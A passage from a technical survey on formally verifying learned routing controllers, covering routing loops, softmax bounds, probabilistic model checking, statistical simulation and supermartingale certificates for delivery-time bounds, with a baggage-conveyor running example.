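Loops are a practical problem for learned routing in computer networks. *EdgeML* (2021) reports that they can have "a catastrophic impact", including slow training and broken connections. Its remedy is to find all the loop-free paths from a packet's entry point to its destination and allow each router only the exits on those paths. The paper says it is easy to prove that the resulting routes have no loops.

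The rule as described doesn't prevent all loops. If we add a diverter C that can send bags to either A or B, the paths C–A–B–sink and C–B–A–sink are both loop-free. The rule therefore lets A and B send bags to each other, so a bag can still go back and forth between them. A stricter rule would allow a move only if it reduces the shortest possible remaining time. That time is 10 seconds from A and 15 from B, so B could send bags to A but not the reverse. This would remove the loop, but A would have no alternative if its direct exit broke down.

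*Reinforcing Reachable Routes* describes another approach, in which the controller chooses an exit based on the path already taken. A bag that reached B from A would have to continue to the sink, and T from A would be 25 − 15p, or at most 25 seconds. The state then has to include the bag's history. With 20 diverters, there are about 10 million combinations of the current diverter and the set of others already visited.

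### Controllers that always take the top score

Some controllers always take the exit with the highest score instead of choosing at random. In the example, a bag at A then either leaves directly in 10 seconds, leaves through B in 25, or circles forever. Small changes in the scores can switch between these outcomes. Suppose the direct exit's score is 0.01 higher at both diverters, and a perturbation makes it 0.01 lower. T then goes from 10 seconds to infinity, whereas with softmax it rises from 18.27 to 18.39 seconds.

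This breaks the splitting argument, which relied on T changing very little within a small enough cell. But the top-score rule also makes some questions simpler. A single joint query can determine whether any permitted input makes A prefer B while B prefers A. If the answer is "no", every bag arrives within 25 seconds, which is a limit on individual deliveries and not only on the average. If the direct exit always has the higher score at A, every bag entering there takes 10 seconds. A large conveyor system may have a great many routes and loops to check, but each check is an ordinary query about score differences. (The queries should include ties, since the engineer may not know how the program breaks them.)

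There is evidence that these loops occur. *Towards Near-Real-Time Telemetry-Aware Routing with Neural Routing Algorithms* (Boltres, Freymuth and colleagues, 2026) compared several neural routers in a packet-level simulation, and only FieldLines lost packets because they reached the limit of 64 hops. FieldLines comes from *Learning Sub-Second Routing Optimization in Computer Networks requires Packet-Level Dynamics* (2024), and it chooses the next router directly for each destination. The other neural routers output link weights, which a shortest-path algorithm uses to choose the route. That seems to avoid most loops, but a verifier would have to model the shortest-path calculation as well as the network.

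### More than two exits

At a two-way diverter, a limit on a probability is a limit on one score difference. With three exits, let a and b be the second and third scores minus the first. The probability of the first exit is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

so p₁ ≥ 0.6 means e^a + e^b ≤ 2/3. The exponentials no longer drop out, because taking logarithms doesn't separate a sum. Three points show that the boundary is curved:

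| a | b | p₁ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.511 | −2.708 | 0.60 |
| −2.708 | −0.511 | 0.60 |
| −1.609 | −1.609 | 0.71 |

The third point is halfway between the other two. If the condition were linear in the scores, p₁ would be 0.60 there as well.

The simplest repair is to bound each score difference separately. If a lies between −2 and −1, and b between −3 and −1.5, then p₁ is at least 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹·⁵), or about 0.628, and at most about 0.844. These limits are sound, but they're loose if a and b can't both reach their extremes for the same input. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derive curved bounds that follow softmax more closely and still suit convex optimisation, which solvers handle well. In some of their numerical tests with more than two outputs, the tightest lower bound was at least three times closer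 to the true value than the next tightest. They describe formal reasoning about softmax outputs as "under-explored".

When bounds alone don't settle a query, the verifier also has to split it into smaller cases. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends this approach, called branch and bound, beyond ReLU to functions such as the sigmoid and to multiplication. The method is part of α,β-CROWN and supports general nonlinear calculations, which should include a three-way softmax. In principle, an engineer could add the formula for T to the end of the network and have the verifier bound T directly.

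Another option is to change the controller so that it first chooses between exit 1 and the rest, and then between exits 2 and 3. Each choice would have two scores, so limits on its probability would be linear again.

### Formulas that grow too long

Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (*Parametric Markov Chains*, 2017) prove that exponential growth in formulas like the one for T can be unavoidable. They construct chains with k unknown probabilities, only k + 3 states and no loops, where the formula for the probability of reaching the goal has 2^k terms when multiplied out. This contradicts an earlier claim that such formulas can be computed in polynomial time, though the claim holds for a single unknown.

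Their experiments also show how quickly the problem becomes impractical. One family of test chains has a separate unknown for every possible move. The table compares the two existing solvers in Storm with a new one that avoids repeatedly simplifying fractions:

| States | Unknowns | Storm's solvers | New solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0.5–0.6 s | 0.06 s |
| 5 | 30 | 42–44 s | 2.1 s |
| 6 | 42 | over 30 min | 221 s |
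| 7 | 56 | over 30 min | over 30 min |

A conveyor system is an easier case because each diverter adds only one unknown per destination and connects to few other diverters. The number of unknowns seems to matter more than the number of states. In another test, Storm's faster solver handled 25,103 equations with two unknown probabilities in 140 seconds.

Long formulas are inconvenient but don't seriously hinder verification. When the probabilities are fixed numbers, solving seven equations takes roughly a hundred multiplications, and an ordinary computer can easily solve a thousand equations. Policy iteration and the bilinear program don't need the formula written out. The engineer can no longer read off which probabilities matter from a long formula, but can still calculate sensitivities at any particular point.

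### Errors in the model of the conveyors

A proof about delivery time depends on the accuracy of the belt times in the equations. At the worst corner, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a bag takes A's direct exit with overall probability 0.88. If that exit really takes 12 seconds instead of 10, the worst-case average rises by 0.88 × 2, or about 1.76 seconds, to 18.24 seconds. That exceeds the 17-second target the engineer proved using the 10-second figure.

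Errors of this sort are easy to allow for. T never falls when a belt time rises, so the engineer can use the longest plausible average time for every belt. If every belt time rises by the same percentage, T rises by that percentage too, and the proof of the 17-second target still holds with a uniform error of about 3%. A missing conveyor or an unmodelled breakdown is harder to allow for because it changes the equations.

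A learned controller that does well in an idealised model can do worse under realistic conditions, as tests of neural routers for computer networks have shown. In 2024, FieldLines and M-Slim outperformed shortest-path routing in heavy traffic, in a simulation that gave them instant information about the whole network. Boltres and colleagues later tested them with realistic delays in sharing information about congestion and computing the neural network's answer. Each test simulated two seconds of traffic, with a routing decision every 5 milliseconds. Both delivered less data than the best shortest-path method, as did an older neural router, MAGNNETO. The study's new router, LOGGIA, did better than shortest-path routing, but on a model of Google's B4 network it did so under realistic delays only when each router in the network gathered its own information and made its own decisions.

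A proof that assumed information arrives instantly could have been mathematically correct and still wrong about the real network. Even the newer simulation leaves out some delays, such as the time a router needs to update its forwarding table. Baggage systems are less exposed to this error because messages between diverters travel much faster than bags, which take seconds to cross a conveyor. An outdated embedding after a belt failure could matter more in these systems.

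### A good average and a late bag

Suppose the model is right and the engineer has proved an average of at most 16.47 seconds. An airport may also want to know how many bags take a minute or longer. Markov's inequality gives a limit that depends only on the mean: for any quantity that is never negative, the probability that it is at least t is at most the mean divided by t. The table compares this with the actual probabilities at the worst corner:

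| Delivery takes at least | Limit from Markov's inequality | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 54.9% | 12.8% |
| 60 s | 27.5% | 0.42% |
| 120 s | 13.7% | 0.00045% |

So the proved average alone allows more than a quarter of bags to take a minute or longer. To guarantee that at most 1% exceed some limit, the airport would have to set that limit at about 27 minutes. The inequality is weak because it must also cover a system where most bags arrive almost instantly and the rest are very late. No bag entering at A can arrive in less than 10 seconds, so the inequality can be applied only to the time above 10 seconds. This lowers the maximum share of bags that could take a minute or longer to 12.9%.

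A better bound requires adding the elapsed time to the state. With 20 diverters and a one-minute deadline counted in whole seconds, this makes about 1,200 states, and the probability of a late delivery still follows from linear equations. But each routing probability now appears in many equations, one for each possible arrival time, so the exact worst case may no longer be at a corner. If the engineer lets the probability vary separately at each arrival time, the corners still give a sound but looser bound.

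As long as bags can keep looping, no calculation can guarantee a deadline for every one of them. *Hard-Real-Time Routing in Probabilistic Graphs to Minimize Expected Delay* (Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues) changes the routing rule instead. In its example, a traveller has to reach the airport within 60 minutes. The first road takes either 10 or 30 minutes, with equal probability. From there, one route takes 10 minutes on average but up to 50, and another takes at most 30. Always taking the route with the better average gives a mean of 30 minutes, but the journey could take 80. The safe strategy takes that route only if the first road took 10 minutes. This raises the mean to 40 minutes but guarantees arrival within 60.

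Their rule allows a move only if the worst-case time for that move plus some onward route fits within the time remaining. In the baggage example, A could send a bag to B only with at least 20 seconds left: 5 to reach B, 5 to return and 10 to leave by the direct exit. The system could enforce this by blocking disallowed exits before softmax, just as it blocks nodes that aren't neighbours. The guarantee requires reliable upper limits on the belt times. Wrong averages may make deliveries slower than necessary, but the deliveries still meet the deadline.

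### Assumptions, failures and repairs

| Assumption | Failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The states are few enough to list | 20 belts with 10 load levels have 10^20 combinations | Use ranges of probabilities that hold for every load, or a method that needs no list |
| The weights stay fixed | The probabilities change during a delivery | Use ranges that hold throughout, or repeat the proof after each update |
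| Bags don't affect each other | The mean is 19.6 s where the single-bag formula gives 11.5 s | Use guaranteed upper limits on belt times; for a few bags, use a joint chain |
| Every bag eventually arrives | The mean is infinite | Prove a lower limit on the probability of leaving each loop, or forbid loops |
| Choices are random | T can jump from 10 s to infinity | Check which routes and loops the scores allow |
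| Each diverter has two exits | Limits on probabilities are no longer linear in the scores | Bound softmax and split, or make two-way choices in sequence |
| The formula for T is short | It can have 2^k terms for k diverters | Solve the equations numerically |
| The belt times are right | A 2 s error raises the worst case from 16.47 to 18.24 s | Use upper limits on the average belt times |
| The mean is what matters | A mean of 16.47 s alone allows 27.5% of bags to take a minute or longer | Add elapsed time to the state, or block exits that could miss the deadline |

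## What can be proved when the states cannot be listed?

An engineer who can't list every state can list only those the controller reaches, group similar states into regions, simulate deliveries, or look for a function whose average decrease at each step proves a bound. Most published results from these methods concern probabilities, such as the chance of a collision within seven steps. Bounds on expected time are rarer and come mainly from the last method.

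### Building only the states that the controller reaches

Probabilistic model checkers such as Storm and PRISM need the whole Markov chain, but they don't need the parts of the environment that the controller never visits. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build the chain by running the controller. Their program starts from the initial state, runs the neural network on it and notes every action with positive probability. It adds all the states those actions can lead to, then does the same for each new state until there are none left. The probability of moving from s to s′ is

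P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the controller picks action a in state s, and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′. In the paper's example, the controller picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to position B with probability 0.2, so the chain moves to B with probability 0.06.

The model checker runs the network without analysing it, so the network's size hardly matters. One test controller had two layers and 1,024 neurons, while Maaz and Chan's bilinear program often ran out of time with 120 ReLUs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the bilinear program covers a whole perturbation set, while the model checker covers one fixed controller with one set of inputs.

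For that one controller, the answer is exact apart from numerical error, as with Gurobi's tolerances. This error matters most when bags circulate for a long time. Many model checkers use value iteration, which starts with a rough estimate for every state and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours' values. If both diverters in the two-diverter example send a bag to the sink with probability 0.0001, the estimates can still be 0.01 seconds too low after an update that changes them by only a millionth of a second, so the error is 10,000 times the size of the change. According to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), the usual rule of stopping when the changes become small can give arbitrarily wrong results, and researchers have since developed safer rules for many settings.

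Gross and Spieker tested their method on three small games. In Freeway a chicken crosses a road, in Crazy Climber a player climbs a wall while objects fall, and in Avoidance an agent dodges two moving obstacles. They compared the real controller, which chooses at random, with a simplified one that always takes the most probable action:

| Question | States, top action only | States, random choice | States in the whole model | Probability, top action only | Probability, random choice |
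|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 123 | 496 | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 8,192 | 40,960 | 40,960 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 625 | 15,625 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The controller that chose actions at random reached every state in all three models, so leaving out unreachable states saved nothing. The simplified controller reached far fewer, but in Crazy Climber it gave exactly the wrong answer, probably because the question has no time limit. Any small chance of a collision that keeps recurring eventually makes a collision certain, and the simplified controller never takes the improbable actions that cause one.

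Verifying Crazy Climber took 1,313 seconds, nearly all of it spent building the chain, at a rate of about 31 states per second. At that rate, building a chain for the 14 million arrangements of five bags on 27 conveyor sections would take about five days, and building one for ten bags would take about 200,000 years.

The experiments report only probabilities, but the method can also compute expected delivery times. Budde and colleagues describe the expected reward collected before reaching a goal as a standard query in probabilistic model checking. If the reward for each move is its belt time, this expected reward is the expected delivery time. The method can compute it when the list of reached states is short enough, the states and actions are discrete, and the controller has no memory.

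*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to a language model that picks each action from the current state alone. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) applies it to controllers that language models write, and compares each with the best probability any controller could achieve, which Storm can also compute. The software, COOL-MC, still has to query the controller once for every reachable state. A large language model takes much longer per query than a small network, so long lists of states are even less practical for it.

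### Grouping states into regions

When states include continuous quantities such as a car's speed, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into regions and find a range for each action's probability that holds throughout the region. This gives an interval Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states in which each move has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. It is a decision process because it also includes a choice of which part of a region the system is in, and the analysis assumes the worst choice.

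To find the ranges, the program computes the lowest and highest value of each logit over the region, using mixed-integer linear programs like those in Maaz and Chan's method. An action's highest possible probability comes from combining its own highest logit with the lowest logits of the other actions. (The formula as printed uses one minus the lowest logit for the other actions. That looks like a slip, since it can make the upper limit too low.)

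The ranges are sound but often wider than necessary. Suppose one logit varies from 1 to 3 over the region and the other from 0 to 2, but the first is always 1 higher. The probability of the first action is then 0.73 throughout. If the logits are bounded separately, their difference could be anything from −1 to 3, so the computed range is 0.27 to 0.95. For a controller with two actions, bounding the difference directly, as in the airport queries, would avoid this unnecessary width.

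If a region's range of probabilities is wider than a chosen threshold, the program splits the region. It samples 1,000 points inside, looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones, and repeats until the ranges are narrow enough. It then works out where each action leads from each piece, which gives the regions for the next step, and continues for a fixed number of steps k. Bacci and Parker prove that the worst-case probability of failure within k steps in this model is at least as high as the true probability. Their guarantee covers every starting state in the initial regions, but it does not bound an expected time.

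Wide probability ranges loosen the bound quickly because the analysis assumes the worst case at every step. A controller with a 1% chance of a fatal action at each of seven steps fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%. If the analysis can establish only that the chance per step is between 1% and 11%, it must use 11% each time, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.89⁷, or 56%.

The same thing happened in Bacci and Parker's cruise-control test, in which a car follows another and must not overtake it. The controller had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and chose between speeding up and slowing down. All these results are for seven steps:

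| Widest range allowed | Shape of regions | States in the interval model | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rectangles | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 min |
| 0.5 | Octagons | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 min |
| 0.33 | Rectangles | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 min |
| 0.33 | Octagons | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 min |

To save time, the program reused an old region whenever a new one lay entirely inside it. Without this shortcut, the tightest upper bound on the same controller's failure probability was 0.031, after 152 minutes, so the bound of 0.62 is an effect of the coarse regions. Seven steps is also a short horizon. It was typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check in three hours, and for a balancing pendulum the limit was six.

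An engineer could also use regions to bound expected delivery time. The rectangle of ranges for p and q in the two-diverter example is already a small interval model. Its worst expected time from A is 16.5 seconds when p is at least 0.6 and q at least 0.2. If a coarse region of belt loads lowers the minimum p to 0.4, the worst case rises to 22.7 seconds, or 34.4 seconds if the minimum is 0.2.

With no limit on the number of steps, coarse regions can also create loops that the real system doesn't have. Suppose a bag moves along a 10-metre belt at 1 metre per step, and each region is 2 metres long. A bag somewhere in the first region could still be there after one step, so in the worst-case analysis it can stay there forever. The bound on its expected time is then infinite, even though a real bag reaches the end in at most ten steps. Regions no longer than 1 metre would fix this, but a controller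 with many inputs may need a huge number of regions to remove all such loops.

Software for solving these models is now easier to find. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Storm supports interval Markov decision processes. But Bacci and Parker's program spent most of its running time building the regions rather than solving the model.

### Estimating performance by simulation

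Simulation needs no list of states, because the simulator only has to store the current one. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) connect a neural controller to *modes*, a program that simulates a random process many times and reports how far the average could be from the true value. They test it on Racetrack, in which a car has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall. At each step the controller picks one of nine accelerations, and 20% of the time the choice has no effect.

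Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always enough. Let each run produce a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If μ is the true mean and X̄ is the average of k independent runs, then

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side should be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

k ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

With an error ε of 0.01, this is 3.689/0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a controller with 20 belt loads needs no more runs than one with two diverters. Halving the error, though, requires four times as many runs.

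Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1, so its bounds are looser than necessary for yes-or-no outcomes. For these outcomes, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. This interval needs at most 9,701 runs for the same error and confidence.

Gros and colleagues allowed an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, and stopped any run after 10,000 steps. They enlarged one map until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed from each starting point barely grew, but the time per starting point grew roughly in proportion to the map's size, because longer tracks take longer to drive. Each call to the network took 1 to 4 milliseconds.

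The simulations also found faults that did not show up in the training records. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the controller's average reward and overall chance of finishing both rose slightly, but in one area near the start, its chance of finishing fell below 25%.

The 95% confidence applies to each starting point separately. On a map with 500 starting points, an average of up to 25 estimates could be off by more than 0.01, with no way to tell which. The guarantee also depends on the statistical method. The number of runs in the Racetrack tests varied with the controller, so *modes* wasn't using the fixed number of runs that Hoeffding's method requires. Budde and colleagues list an adaptive method by Chen as the program's earlier default, and note that it seems reliable in practice but has no proof for probabilities near one half.

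Some other methods are demonstrably unreliable. A common one simulates until the confidence interval is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues tested it on 44 benchmark problems with a nominal confidence of 95%. On the worst of them, the interval contained the true value only 72% of the time.

### Why simulated delivery times need a cap

The Racetrack experiments measured the probabilities of crashing and finishing, although Gros and colleagues mention the expected number of steps to the goal as another property of interest. It is a harder one, because Hoeffding's inequality needs to know the largest possible outcome. If delivery times lie between 0 and b seconds, the required number of runs is

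k ≥ b² · ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

Estimating the mean to within 1 second requires about 26,600 runs with a limit of 120 seconds and about 664,000 with a limit of 600 seconds.

When bags can go round a loop any number of times, delivery time has no upper bound b, and no number of runs can make up for the lack of one. Suppose one bag in 100,000 goes missing for 12 days. Those bags add about 10 seconds to the mean delivery time, but there is an 83% chance that 18,445 simulated deliveries will include none of them. In that case, the results would be the same even if the missing bags took 12 years.

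One remedy is to cap the delivery time, as Gros and colleagues did by stopping runs at 10,000 steps. The capped mean is never higher than the true mean, but limiting the difference requires a further assumption. For instance, an engineer might prove that a bag in any state has at least a 50% chance of arriving within the next minute. The chance that it is still travelling after ten minutes is then at most 0.5¹⁰, and if it is, it needs at most two more minutes on average. Capping the time at ten minutes therefore lowers the mean by at most 0.12 seconds.

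Budde and colleagues prove that one can always derive a cap for a finite Markov chain from its number of states, smallest transition probability and largest reward. But the result isn't practical. In their example, a chain with five states and a smallest transition probability of 0.05 requires a cap of more than 100 million rounds of five steps each.

The method therefore gives only a lower bound, which needs no cap on delivery times because they can't be negative. With 18,445 runs, it replaces the longest 1% of the times with zero and averages the results. At the worst corner of the two-diverter example, where the true mean is 16.47 seconds, this would give a bound of about 15.9 seconds. An engineer could then reject a target of 15.5 seconds with 95% confidence. Simulation alone could not establish that the controller meets a target of 17 seconds, however many runs were used. On the benchmark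 problems, each tenfold increase in runs reduced the gap between the bound and the true value by a factor of 2.6 on average.

### A function that proves the bound

An upper bound on an expected time is possible without listing states, simulating runs or knowing the longest delivery. Suppose V is a function that assigns a number to each state and is never negative. Suppose also that, in every state x outside the goal, one step lowers it by at least 1 on average:

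E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − 1

Then the expected number of steps to the goal is at most V(start).

To prove this, let N be the number of steps to the goal, and stop the process once it gets there. Write vₙ for the average value of V after n steps. On the next step, V falls by at least 1 on average if the process hasn't arrived, and stays the same if it has. Therefore

vₙ₊₁ ≤ vₙ − P(N > n)

Adding up the first n of these inequalities gives

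P(N > 0) + P(N > 1) + … + P(N > n − 1) ≤ v₀ − vₙ ≤ V(start)

where the last step uses the fact that V is never negative. As n grows, the sum on the left approaches E[N], because the average of a whole number that is never negative equals the sum of its chances of exceeding 0, 1, 2 and so on. So E[N] ≤ V(start). The proof also shows that the process reaches the goal with probability 1, since otherwise the sum would grow without limit.

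Such a function is called a ranking supermartingale, a type of certificate. When delivery time is measured in seconds, V must fall by at least the average time of the next move, rather than by 1.

The two-diverter example has a very simple certificate, with V = 17 at A, 22 at B and 0 at the sink. The average time of the next move plus the average of V afterwards is

at A: 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 22) = 27 − 17p

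at B: 20q + (1 − q)(5 + 17) = 22 − 2q

If p is at least 0.6, the value at A is at most 16.8, which is below 17. The value at B is at most 22 for every q. These two inequalities prove the 17-second target for bags entering at A, so there is no need to solve for T or search for the worst corner. The numbers 17 and 22 can differ from the expected times, as they do here, because a certificate only has to fall fast enough.

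If the true expected time remaining is finite, it is a certificate, because it falls by exactly the average time of the next move. A learned estimate of it is therefore a sensible first guess. DQN-Routing's scores, when perfectly trained on time alone, correspond to 10 seconds from A and 15 from B. These fail the check because they would be right only if the controller always made the faster choice. Adding 7 seconds to both gives 17 and 22, which pass. An engineer can use inaccurate scores to find a proof, as long as the proof doesn't depend on their accuracy.

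Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* for general requirements on how a system behaves over time. They show that if a controller meets such a requirement with probability 1, its value function provides a certificate, given a suitable reward and some conditions on the process. One can therefore look for a certificate by estimating a value function and then checking it. The certificate guarantees that the controller meets the requirement with probability 1, but it isn't designed to bound the time this takes. One could derive a time bound from it, but the bound would be poor because the value function discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an expected time of at most 100 steps, the certificate is guaranteed to fall by only about 0.0037 per step and can be as high as 100, so dividing the two gives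 a bound of up to 27,000 steps.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

A certificate is easy to guess for two diverters, but guessing is hopeless for a complicated continuous system, where a second neural network can learn one instead. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) alternate between training the certificate and checking it. The training program places a grid of points over the states outside the goal and simulates several possible next states from each. It penalises the certificate wherever the average of V over those next states isn't far enough below V at the grid point.

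Training on samples is not a proof, so the checker must account for both the randomness and the states between grid points. To handle the randomness, it divides the possible disturbances into small cells and uses interval arithmetic to find an upper limit on V over each cell. The sum of these limits, each weighted by the size of its cell, is a guaranteed upper limit on the average of V after one step.

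For the states between grid points, the checker uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly a function can change. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, it is enough for V to fall on average by more than τK at each grid point, where

K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system and the controller. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most τ·L_V. It changes the average of V after the next step by at most τ·L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1), because the next state depends on the current one both directly and through the controller's action. Together, these changes are at most τK. If the check fails at some grid point, the program simulates more next states from it, retrains the certificate and repeats the check.

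Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Each step halves a number x and adds noise that averages zero and never exceeds 0.1 in size. The goal is to bring x within 0.4 of zero, and the proposed certificate is V(x) = 10|x|. Outside the goal, V falls by 5|x| on average, which is always at least 2. Starting at x = 1, where V is 10, the expected number of steps is therefore at most 10/2 = 5. (The true number is two.)

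Checking only grid points gives a weaker result. V has Lipschitz constant 10, and the next state changes half as fast as the current one, so K is 10 × (0.5 + 1) = 15. With τ at 0.1, the guaranteed fall between grid points is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the bound becomes 20 steps. With τ at 0.01, the guaranteed fall is 1.85 and the bound is 5.4 steps. A certificate that guarantees only a tiny fall can therefore pass the check and still give a useless time bound.

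Lechner and colleagues prove the general version, that the expected time to reach the goal is at most V(start)/ε if V falls by at least ε on average at each step. They also show that if no single step can move the system very far, the probability of taking longer than t steps shrinks exponentially with t. This second result would be useful for an airport, because Markov's inequality alone gave very weak limits on late bags.

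The experiments used an inverted pendulum and another system, both with two state variables and random disturbances. The controllers had two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs, and the certificates had one. The pendulum's certificate passed on the second round and the other system's on the fourth. A map for the pendulum shows how the resulting limits on expected time vary with the starting state.

The grid is the main obstacle to handling more state variables. With 500 points along each coordinate, it has 250,000 points for two variables, 62.5 billion for four and about 10⁵⁴ for 20 belt loads. Lechner and colleagues suggest making the grid finer only where necessary, which might help with four variables but seems unlikely to be enough for 20.

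### Certificates for expected cost

*Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the airport's question. It gives upper and lower bounds on the expected total reward, which could again be travel time, when random noise affects what the controller observes.

An upper certificate h must satisfy

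reward for this step + E[h(next state)] ≤ h(current state)

and a lower certificate satisfies the same condition with ≥. The bounds then come from the value of h at the start, minus a limit on its values at the end. Zhi and colleagues assume that the process ends after a finite expected time, which they check separately with the method of Lechner and colleagues.

Certificates were trained for four standard control tasks. The largest was CartPole, in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and observes four variables. For each starting state, the plotted bounds enclose the average of 200 simulated runs. With Gaussian noise, training and checking the upper certificate took about three times as long for CartPole as for B1, a task with two variables.

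The grid check gives loose bounds on delivery times because it requires the certificate to fall at each step by the largest reward that any step can give, rather than by that step's own reward. This makes no difference if every step counts as 1, but with belt times between 5 and 20 seconds, it treats every move as taking 20 seconds. At the worst corner of the two-diverter example, a bag makes 2.06 moves on average, so even a perfect certificate couldn't prove a bound below about 41 seconds, although the true mean is 16.47 seconds. Using each state's average belt time instead would fix this.

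The proof also assumes that the controller's output changes gradually with its input. The CartPole controller chooses between two discrete actions, so unless something such as softmax smooths the choice, the grid check doesn't cover states close to where the controller switches actions.

More recent research has extended certificates to more kinds of properties, but has made less progress on increasing the number of state variables. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) gives a general way to turn certificates that something happens with probability 1 into bounds on its probability. The framework also covers long-run bounds on accumulated costs, and the paper demonstrates its algorithm on several systems with infinitely many states. By contrast, Abate, Contro and colleagues experiment on a grid world small enough for PRISM to check independently.

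*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Neustroev and colleagues for continuous-time systems, but the method's examples still have only two dimensions. The paper notes that SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints, perform worse as the number of state variables grows. Some also return false counterexamples, which lead to unnecessary rounds of training. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the need for scalable methods "acute".

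Both papers discuss replacing the exhaustive check with a statistical one. Testing the certificate's conditions on random samples can show, with high confidence, that they hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. More samples make that part smaller, and no grid is needed. But for an expected delivery time, even a small exception can undermine the bound, because a bag that enters that part might never leave it.

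## What is checked instead when expected performance is out of reach?

The methods described so far all need a model of what follows each decision, such as a plan of the conveyors or a simulator. On the internet, the result of a decision also depends on everybody else's traffic, which is much harder to model. Researchers who verify learned controllers in computer networking therefore rarely try to bound average performance. Instead, they check requirements that any sensible controller should meet, either for a single decision or over a few decisions in a row. For example, a video player with good bandwidth and a full buffer should not choose the lowest quality.

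### Jobs, videos and a lone sender

Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, introduced Verily, which they describe as the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning. Verily turns requirements into queries for Marabou. They tried it on DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a computer cluster; Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video; and Custard, which sets how fast a sender transmits data.

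The DeepRM requirements concern a cluster with 10 units of processing capacity and 10 of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs everything for 20 steps. To describe a situation such as "half the cluster is free and five small jobs are waiting", Kazak and colleagues fixed the inputs that describe the jobs and put limits on those that describe resource use. Marabou proved that DeepRM always starts a single large job when the cluster is empty. It refuted the other three requirements:

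- start one of five small jobs when half the cluster is free
- wait when the cluster is full and five small jobs are queuing
- wait when the cluster is full and five large jobs are queuing

Each query took a few seconds on a laptop. Part of the problem was that the input format, originally designed for displaying the system on a screen, allowed many different inputs to describe the same level of resource use, and some of these meaningless differences changed the decision.

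Pensieve downloads video in four-second chunks, each available at six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). Kazak and colleagues required it to choose the highest bitrate when one chunk remained, the buffer was quite full and recent chunks had all arrived quickly at the highest bitrate. They required the lowest bitrate when the buffer was nearly empty and recent chunks had arrived slowly at the lowest bitrate. Pensieve's inputs include past download times and throughputs, whose product must equal the chunk's size. Marabou couldn't express that product, so the team ran 160 queries for each requirement, each with fixed download times and a matching range of throughputs. Each query took about 40 seconds, for a total of some 100 minutes per requirement. Pensieve violated both requirements, and in 55 of the counterexamples to the first, it chose the lowest bitrate instead of the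 highest. This approach can find faults, but even if all 160 queries had found no counterexample, they wouldn't have proved that the requirement held, because all other download times would have remained unchecked.

Kazak and colleagues checked whether a sender using Custard, alone on a link, could get stuck at a rate far below the link's capacity. If every entry in the controller's recent history is the same and it keeps its rate, its next input will be identical, so it will keep that rate forever. One query about one decision therefore covers an infinite run. Marabou took about a minute and found no history that would keep the sender stuck at such a low rate. This rules out staying at one low rate forever, but not alternating between two. The result applies to a retrained network rather than the original, because the smooth activation functions had to be replaced with ReLUs.

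Readers are asked to take the failures "with a grain of salt". Some of these systems have hand-written checks that override the network, and the results depend on how long the network was trained and on what data.

### How far an input can move before the decision changes

In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021), Dethise, Canini and Narodytska examined Pensieve more closely. They encoded its network of about 110,000 parameters as a mixed-integer linear program, with binary variables for the ReLUs. Some of their requirements apply only to inputs within set limits of a particular situation.

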